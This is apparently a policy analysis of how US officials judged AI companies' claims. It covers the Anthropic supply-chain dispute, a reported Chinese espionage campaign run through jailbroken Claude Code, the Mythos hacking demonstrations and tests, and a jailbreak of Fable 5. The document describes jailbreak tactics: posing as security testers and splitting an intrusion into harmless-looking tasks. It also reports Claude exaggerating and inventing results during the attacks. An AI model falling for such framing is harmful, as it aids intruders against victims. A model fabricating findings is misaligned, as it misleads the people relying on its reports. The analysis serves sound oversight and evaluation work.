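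The government later backed away from the backdoor claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. The government presented little evidence. Its official rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. The evidence against its case was the 18 months of vetting and the department's own records, which identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. On 27 August the judge ruled that the measures against the company were "illegal and baseless".

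The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The incident shows that a supplier can affect a customer's work through the restrictions it builds into a model beforehand, though in this case nobody had interfered with a running system.

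Anthropic challenged a second designation in a federal appeals court in Washington. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief, this designation rests on a different law. In April the judges refused to suspend it. They reasoned, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, that "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a conflict. That argument didn't depend on what Anthropic could do to a deployed model. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

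Even without a backdoor, the government's argument about trust has some basis. A company that can't alter the copy its customer is running still decides how the next version will behave. This is also true of Google, OpenAI and xAI, which is a reason to test every new version from every supplier before installing it. The buyer's own engineers can separately check who has access to the running copy to find out whether anyone outside can alter it.

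### The case for buying early

The best argument for the department's approach is that officials learn more from using a model than from hearing about it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day tries hundreds of tasks that no salesperson would have picked, and sees the model fail at some of them. Michael said that the department studies what people use GenAI.mil for and spreads the useful ideas. Without this experience, most staff would rely mainly on the company's own account of what the model can do.

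Waiting also has drawbacks. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. If models' time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow 64-fold in those two years, and a product tested at the start of the process would no longer be on sale by the end.

However, users learn only from the mistakes they notice. Suppose an office has a chatbot draft 100 memos, ten contain a serious error, and staff catch three. They will think the error rate is 3% when it is 10%, and each month without a disaster will make them more confident. Experience with office work also transfers poorly to war. Someone who has spent a year using a chatbot to write job descriptions knows very little about whether it can judge the best time for an air strike.

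Early purchases can include tests that correct for this. Maven's managers tried out several vendors' products under relatively small contracts before committing to larger ones. GenAI.mil now offers models from three companies to the same workforce, so the department could give all three the same logistics problem, remove the companies' names from the answers and have experienced staff grade them. The test would cost little compared with the close to $30 billion the Pentagon is requesting for AI supercomputers and other computing infrastructure in fiscal year 2027. That request is more than 35 times the combined ceiling of the four agreements.

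## Anthropic's report of AI-run espionage, November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to spy on companies and governments, and that Claude had carried out most of the operation. Five weeks later the report was the main subject of a congressional hearing. The attack very probably happened, but the public had no way to check how much of it Claude had done. Several people at the hearing made the attack sound more autonomous, or more clearly aimed at the United States, than Anthropic had.

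### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. A group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which would be roughly one target in six if that means about five.

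The hackers built a program that divided each intrusion into small tasks and passed them to Claude, which they jailbroke partly by pretending to be security testers. Claude then used mostly publicly available security tools to search for weaknesses, break in and sort the stolen data by intelligence value. The hackers chose the targets, approved the move from searching to breaking in, and decided what to steal, so this was misuse rather than loss of control.

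Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work. It also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The hackers had to check everything Claude reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic corrected its public summary a day after publishing it. The first version gave the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second", and the corrected version described thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". An official who relied on the first version would have thought the attack was hundreds of times faster than it was.

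### Did the attack happen?

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Those who expose a hacking campaign usually publish them so that other organisations can search their own networks. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts this with a recent warning about Chinese espionage from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* makes the same comparison with the security firm Volexity, which in October had published indicators for another group that it believed was using language models. One consultant described Anthropic's report as "90% Flex 10% Value".

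Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of the critics in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Those organisations could check Anthropic's claim, but most officials could not.

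There were still good reasons to believe that the attack took place. Anthropic admitted that hackers had got past its safeguards. It said it had notified victims, the authorities and other AI companies, any of whom could have exposed an invented attack. One of its staff later repeated the account to Congress under oath. Anthropic did gain from looking powerful and vigilant, but that is more reason to doubt its description of the attack than to doubt that the attack happened.

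The evidence that China was responsible is weaker. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and activity that kept to office hours and stopped for a Chinese holiday. He said he could not disclose everything. Hackers can fake their working hours, and several other countries share China's time zone. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch it, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen.

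The Daily Herald reported that China denied involvement and that the relevant US agencies did not comment on the report. China would have denied involvement whether or not it was responsible. MITRE ATT&CK, a reference catalogue of hacking methods and campaigns, attributes the operation to a "likely China nexus" group, but this shows only that the catalogue had included the report. Anthropic had "high confidence" in 2025 that the group was state-sponsored and called it "suspected" in a 2026 report. Anthropic may not have become less confident, since the later report uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general.

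### How much did Claude do?

The 80–90% figure depends on what counts as work. Anthropic's full report applied it to tactical work, while its public summary applied it to "the campaign". Its witness in Congress applied it to work that had previously required humans. Anthropic said it had inferred the figure from the pace, volume and pattern of activity, but it did not publish the calculation.

Two examples in the full report allow a rough check of Anthropic's estimate. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the ranges were two to six hours and five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the human share was between about 1% and 14%, which fits the estimate.

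But the examples leave out the framework. Klein said people had built it, and called that the hardest part of the whole system. Suppose people spent 50 hours supervising all 30 intrusions, and Claude did work that would have taken them another 450 hours. Claude's share of the work is then 90%. If the framework took 150 hours to build, the share falls to 69%. If the group then attacks 30 more targets with the same framework, the share rises to 78%. The critics were right that the operation needed skilled people, but they had to do much of that work only once.

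Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but listed what outsiders still didn't know: which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the results were. Anthropic's summary partly answers the question about human involvement, with "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. The attack's speed doesn't show which tasks AI sped up compared with standard tools, because ordinary scanning software also works much faster than a person.

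Anthropic and its critics disagreed less about novelty than the argument suggested. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic later told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group went further and, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, refused to believe that attackers could get more out of the models than everyone else did. This was too sceptical even then, because researchers at New York University had built a similar framework with ChatGPT earlier in 2025 and automated large parts of a ransomware attack.

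### How Congress used the report

When Senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". David Sacks had made the same charge against Anthropic a month earlier. LeCun was not neutral either, because Meta competed with Anthropic and gave away models that regulation might restrict.

On 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei, asking him to testify. Of the letter's 12 footnotes, 11 cite Anthropic's report. The other cites a Wall Street Journal story published the day the report came out, which probably drew on the same disclosure. The committee was fairly careful to attribute the main claims to Anthropic, and it mentioned Claude's fabrications. Its press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called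 the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a more modest description than Anthropic's own. By contrast, Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) called it "the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack" without attributing the claim to the company.

Two senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), also relied on Anthropic's report, but they wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and asked better questions. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they asked what contact his office had had with Anthropic, whether the group had targeted the United States and whether any such attack had succeeded. The government might have been able to answer the last two from its own intelligence, which would have given Congress a second source.

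The hearing took place on 17 December, and the transcript is the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, represented the company. The other witnesses were Royal Hansen of Google, Eddy Zervigon of the encryption company Quantum XChange, and Michael Coates, whose venture firm invests in cybersecurity start-ups. Three of the four worked for vendors, and Coates had a financial stake in the same market. No government officials or prominent critics of the report testified. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that he hoped to hear from CISA soon.

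Some of Anthropic's claims changed as other people repeated them.

| Anthropic's account | At the hearing |
|---|---|
| Targets were "foreign governments and global companies" | Coates wrote of "multiple targets across the United States" |
| First documented attack carried out largely without human intervention at scale | Representative Seth Magaziner called it the "first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country" |
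| People chose the targets and approved key steps | Representative Josh Brecheen said such attacks need "little to no human interaction" |
| Claude often exaggerated or invented results | Graham included this in his written statement, but nobody mentioned it aloud |

Some of the "global companies" may have been American, but Anthropic had not said so publicly, and Graham didn't correct Magaziner. Hansen also went beyond his own written statement, which said hackers were "experimenting with" new AI-enabled malware in active operations. In the room, he said they were "deploying" it.

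Members questioned Anthropic's safeguards. Magaziner asked why it had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham answered that the hackers had hidden their location, split the work into harmless-looking pieces and deceived the model. Representative Dale Strong asked what CISA and its parent department could see of such incidents, and Graham did not know. No member asked how Anthropic had arrived at 80–90%, what tied the group to China, or whether anyone else had confirmed the account. Brecheen said that many members "feel really unqualified to be in these discussions".

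Graham asked Congress to establish CAISI permanently in law, improve the sharing of threat intelligence and keep advanced chips from China. In his written statement, he argued that the hackers had to use an American model because export controls had held back China's own models. Two Democrats, Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, criticised President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell better chips to China, and Magaziner cited the attack as a reason not to sell them.

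The attack is weak evidence for this argument, because nobody outside the group knows why it chose Claude. Graham had a better point when he said that Anthropic could detect and stop the hackers because they were using its systems. No American company could do that if the hackers ran a Chinese model on their own computers. This advantage has shrunk since the hearing, because the best downloadable Chinese models are now close behind the leading models.

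Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) concluded that members of Congress could see the danger but didn't know what to do about it. The committee continued to learn from the companies in 2026, including at a closed briefing with Anthropic and OpenAI that CyberScoop reported.

### What it implied about later attacks

A single campaign can show that a kind of attack is possible, but not how common it will become. Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out large attacks of this kind. It also thought hackers were probably using other companies' models in similar ways, although it could see only how people used Claude.

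*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the campaign "genuinely significant" but autonomous attacks in general "largely aspirational". It describes the campaign as one of the first "confirmed" cases, though the only account it cites is Anthropic's. CSIS considers the 2025–2026 breach of nine Mexican government agencies more typical. In that breach, one capable hacker directed every stage and used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster. CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most from AI, because they know enough to spot its mistakes but have lacked the staff for large operations.

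In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the 2025 method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one criminal case, hackers took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. People generally still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so the report can't show how common such attacks are. But it suggests that CSIS's description, "largely aspirational", was out of date within months.

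The later report is also easier to check, because Anthropic included indicators of compromise. One case involves Russian-linked spies who reached their targets through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described independently in July. The two accounts agree, which gives officials some reason to trust Anthropic's investigators, though it can't confirm what they reported in 2025.

CSIS advises policymakers to focus on ordinary defences, such as protecting accounts and repairing known flaws quickly. That advice holds even if Anthropic overstated Claude's share of the work. Coates told Congress that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days. Attackers can exploit well-known flaws on a large scale within a median of five days, so they often don't need a new technique.

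## The Mythos demonstrations, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve warned bankers about the model the same day. Five weeks later, by one congressman's account, members of Congress watched it break into a bank's system and empty the accounts. The alarm was largely justified. Officials soon had independent evidence to check it against, though only after the first warnings, and the demonstration in Congress added little to that evidence.

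### The announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 named partners, among them Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

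A company gives up sales when it holds back a model, so this warning is more credible than a boast about a product anyone can buy. But the free credits also introduced Mythos to some of the world's largest technology companies, which would have to pay for it once the credits ran out. Anthropic also said in the announcement that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which it already favoured.

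Anthropic also published evidence that outsiders could check, describing several flaws that the software's maintainers had since repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

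Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of documents describing many of the flaws that still needed repair. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one letter produces a different code. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the text existed on 7 April. The hash can't show that the flaw was serious or that Mythos found it without help.

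### The warning to the banks

Senior officials heard about the model before the public did. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) cites a source saying that Anthropic had briefed them before the release. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives on a call about the security of AI models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). The call included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. All these companies sold AI, protection against hackers, or both. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Vance, who had championed deregulation, grew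 more worried after a White House briefing on Mythos.

On 7 April Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to make sure they knew of the risk and were taking precautions. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank among Anthropic's named partners, couldn't attend. The headline makes the meeting sound slightly more dramatic than it was, since many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event.

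When Bessent warned the banks about Mythos, his own department couldn't use the model. A week later the Treasury was still asking for access so it could look for flaws, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model*. None of the examples Anthropic had published was specific to banks, although one browser flaw could have let a hacker's website read data from a customer's banking page.

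The warning was still sensible, because it took very little of the bankers' time and banks should be fixing their software anyway. A more disruptive measure, such as ordering banks to take systems offline, would have needed much better evidence.

Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic gave a different reason in its announcement, saying it wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs before it released models of this class. It mentioned talks with officials but no promise to wait for their approval. The two sides may have had a private understanding. If not, Hassett was claiming control over the release that the government didn't have.

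### The British test

UK AISI published the first detailed independent evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, on 13 April, six days after the announcement. It covers two kinds of test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

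The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from beginning to end. UK AISI's corporate range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed to finish another range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it would attack the equipment itself.

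The ranges were easier than a real company's network in several ways. UK AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the test may have understated the model's ability, because Mythos was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and a determined attacker could pay for more.

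Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of reliability. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The result is much more informative about whether Mythos can complete the whole attack, because no earlier model had done so.

### Briefings and a demonstration in Congress

Staff on at least three congressional committees had held or requested briefings from Anthropic within about a week of the Mythos announcement, according to a Politico report relayed by Rajan (2026) in *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*. The same report said CAISI was already testing the model's hacking ability.

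On 23 April Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. OpenAI was releasing its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in stages. Both companies stood to gain if Congress believed that AI had become very good at hacking, so neither rival had much reason to challenge that claim.

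In a separate demonstration, a counterterrorism research centre had recently shown members of the committee jailbroken models that could help someone plan a bombing or a school shooting. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary", and Representative Andy Ogles said most of the material was "readily off the shelf". The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, later called Mythos "scary" too. The jailbroken models were easy to obtain, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos because of what it could do, so an audience's fear is a poor guide to a system's capabilities.

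Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to committee members on 13 May. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* names Logan Graham, who had testified about the espionage campaign in December, as one of the two presenters. Several of the members most responsible for the subject were absent, including Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, and both the chairman and the senior Democrat of its cybersecurity subcommittee.

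There are two public accounts of what the members saw. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* quotes an aide who attended as saying that the demonstration let members see how AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities". Garbarino's account, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026), is much more vivid. He said at an event in June that Anthropic's staff had instructed Mythos to look for a weakness at a bank and drain the accounts, and that the model had done so. Mythos then found and repaired the flaw. Garbarino didn't describe the bank's system, which was presumably a mock-up.

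A mock-up could be an accurate copy of a bank's network or a simple website with one planted flaw, and success against the accurate copy would be much stronger evidence that real banks were at risk. Real banks also have fraud checks, transfer limits and staff who can reverse payments. To judge the danger to banks, an official would have had to ask which of these safeguards the mock-up included.

Garbarino concluded that Congress had to act soon and that defenders needed access to models like Mythos. *It's scary* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is." He added that "95% of my colleagues don't understand what the hell's going on" with AI's capabilities. The figure is his impression rather than a survey result, but he chaired a committee that had been holding hearings and private briefings on the subject for months, and members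 had admitted much the same at the December hearing. The article also reports that he "emerged visibly shaken" from the demonstration, although he made these remarks more than a month after it.

Like Garbarino, the aide concluded that federal agencies should have the most advanced American models. That is reasonable, but it would also bring Anthropic more government customers. Members at the briefing asked whether the government was using Mythos, and particularly whether CISA was, the cybersecurity agency that helps protect banks, power plants and water systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported on 21 April that Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model but that the agency had no access to it. By then, CISA had lost more than a third of its staff.

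The National Security Agency (NSA) did have Mythos, and its director, General Joshua Rudd, briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, on the model. The senators were in a much better position than the House members because their information came from an agency that used Mythos and had no commercial stake in it.

| Date (2026) | Who heard | From whom | Other evidence by then |
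|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Bank chiefs | Bessent and Powell | Repaired flaws that experts could inspect |
| 23 April | House committee staff | Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AISI's first test |
| 13 May | House committee members | Anthropic | The same test, and an update published that day |
| 28 May | European Commission officials | Anthropic | Both UK AISI reports |

### What one success proves

A successful demonstration proves that a system can do the task at least once. That is valuable to anyone who thought the task was impossible, as some members of Congress may have. The demonstration is much weaker evidence of how often the system succeeds.

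A model that succeeds at an attack 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.7^10). A presenter who can keep trying will almost always have a success to show. Even a model that succeeds only 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

The value of a success as evidence therefore depends on how the presenter obtained it. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a model's success rate is 30% or 90%. If the presenter ran the task ten times and showed only the best run, a success should raise the official's probability for the 90% rate from 50% to just 51%. If the presenter ran it once, with no chance to repeat it, a success should raise that probability to 75%. If the audience watched five attempts and the model succeeded in four, the probability should rise to about 92%, despite the failure.

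There is no evidence that Anthropic picked a favorable run. The demonstration was live, so the company could not play back its best recording. But any presenter can still choose a task that the model handled well in rehearsal. The members could have reduced this problem by bringing their own task or by asking how many times Anthropic had tried this one.

Criminals can also tolerate a lower success rate than employers can. A company wouldn't keep an accountant who got 30% of the books right, but a criminal who attacks ten poorly defended companies with a 30% success rate can expect to get into three. If defenders are watching the network, however, a failed attempt may alert them and end the attack, which is why it matters so much that UK AISI's ranges had no defenders.

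### European officials without access

The European Commission had to learn about Mythos without being able to use it. Fortune (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 17 April that Anthropic had been in talks with the EU about its models, including advanced ones not yet released in Europe. On 28 May, seven weeks after the announcement, Commission officials were due in San Francisco to learn more about what Mythos could do. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) says they also planned to ask for access. The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, sought a meeting with Anthropic through the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators.

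An agreement with Anthropic might not have been enough to get access, since the White House had already opposed one plan to include more organisations, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after working with the US government.

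UK AISI's published results gave the Commission good evidence about the model's general ability, but they didn't show which European hospitals or power companies had flaws that Mythos would find. Only someone running the model on those organisations' software could learn that, so access mattered for defence even to officials who fully trusted the British test.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

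In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills an attacker needs, which Anthropic had claimed together. One is finding a weakness in software. The other is writing an exploit, the code that uses a known weakness to crash a program or take control of it.

Epoch combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. At the trend's pace, a model this good at exploiting flaws would have arrived in about November. Even a three-month lead is a clear jump. Some of the underlying scores come from the developers, including one large jump on a benchmark that Anthropic created. Others come from UK AISI and outside researchers, and these support the same conclusion.

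The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Part of that rise came from spending, as Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million in credits for this work. An organisation that searches three times as hard may find three times as many flaws without a better model. Anthropic's figure of more than 10,000 serious flaws found by its partners also doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of more searching.

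The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos found only one minor flaw in its code and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. If earlier tools had already caught nearly all the flaws that any AI could find, even a much better model would have found little. The result suggests that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws, but it can't show how Mythos would perform on the less carefully maintained software that most organisations use.

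The Firefox figures are more favourable to Mythos. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, estimated that Mozilla was fixing about 25 security bugs a month in the browser during 2025. This rose to about 65 a month in February and March, when an older Claude model was searching the code, and to 423 in April with Mythos. Here too, the increase may reflect greater effort as well as a more capable model. Mozilla considered Mythos as good as an elite security researcher, though Mythos found no entirely new types of flaw.

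Epoch thinks Mythos's practical advantage in this area may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Fewer false alarms could help a team confirm more flaws in the same time. A team that can examine 100 reports a week will confirm 20 real flaws if one report in five is correct and 80 if four in five are, even though the software has the same number of flaws.

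### Why some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several hacking tests, and its release caused no wave of attacks. Some commentators concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, but their comparison relied partly on the wrong version of Mythos.

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview and then a stronger one, which it gave to the Glasswing partners in April. For its first report, UK AISI used a weaker version than the one it later received. Its 13 May update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives results for the newer version.

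| Complete attacks | Earlier Mythos Preview | Newer Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" (corporate network) | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower" (industrial equipment) | None | 3 of 10 | None |

Anyone who compared GPT-5.5's results with those in the April report saw a tie. The difference between three and six successes could be luck, since each model made only ten attempts, but the newer Mythos was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower".

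The difference was also hard to see on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. UK AISI's shorter hacking tasks include six that would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos solved all six every time, while GPT-5.5 solved five every time and the sixth when UK AISI lifted a limit on how much computing it could use. Newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench did show a gap. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, less than half of Mythos's lead.

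### Was the alarm justified?

Sceptics first complained that nobody outside Anthropic could check its claims. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a friend in cybersecurity who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The friend didn't doubt some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions Mythos had found the flaws and how much people had helped. These were the right questions in early April. UK AISI soon answered part of them with tests in which people set the goal and the model carried out the attack by itself. Marcus also praised Anthropic's restraint and argued that governments should not have to rely on a chief executive's judgment about what to release.

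Some public claims went too far. In April, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", a claim he later withdrew. iPhones are very hard to break into remotely, and a model may find serious flaws in a system without being able to combine enough of them to take it over. An official who believed the original claim would have overestimated the danger to well-defended networks and might have neglected the badly defended ones, where the British test had shown a real threat.

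Wiblin argues that if GPT-5.5 and some smaller models could do much of what Mythos did, that is a poor reason to relax, because more attackers would soon have the ability and holding back one model would protect less. The debate often mixed up whether Mythos was a great leap over its rivals with how much danger the best available systems posed. The first question matters to Anthropic's reputation and to its customers, but a bank or a ministry needs to know what those systems can do and how soon criminals will have them.

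The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence. GPT-5.5's safeguards may have worked, criminals may have been slow to change their methods, and victims often discover break-ins months later. If a wave of attacks was unlikely within a few weeks even with very capable models on sale, not seeing one should change an official's mind only slightly.

By late June the government had evidence of its own. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computers during a test. This is stronger evidence than the mock bank, because Anthropic had not built the systems for a demonstration. The severity of the flaws is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they posed a grave danger or needed only routine repairs.

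Officials who took the warning seriously in April were therefore right, even those who had little evidence besides Anthropic's word. Epoch concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. Preparing for that was worthwhile whether Mythos was three or seven months ahead of the trend.

In July, Mythos became a standard for judging China's AI. Members of two House committees played a closed war game about what would happen if China obtained "Mythos-level" AI (House Homeland Security Committee, *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise*, 2026). The same week, on 23 July, the British and American institutes published their joint test of China's Kimi K3. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American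 models. That put it close to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos, and below even the earlier version of Mythos. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which only Mythos had done as of April, and its developer, Moonshot, was about to let anyone download it.

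## Amazon's warning about Fable 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak. On 12 June, about a day after Amazon's chief executive told the White House about it, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone. Officials had good reason to take the report seriously, but the public evidence suggests the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get from other models. The government has published nothing that shows otherwise.

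### From a phone call to an order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released the same day, share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5 passes questions on subjects such as cybersecurity to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The administration and UK AISI reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The government raised no objection, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

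Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, give the fullest account of what happened next. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but the order that followed covered only Anthropic's models.

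A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was answering a government request for feedback, which makes the warning seem less accidental. It is still unclear whether anyone in government had asked Amazon to test the model.

On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide how to respond. The person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for Dario Amodei around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. In three calls, he argued that the jailbreak was specific and much less dangerous than one that removed all the safeguards. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and by 10 pm both models were offline.

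The order required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it blocked everyone. Peter Swire, a privacy law scholar, told Scientific American that blocking everyone had been the government's "real goal".

### Amazon as a source

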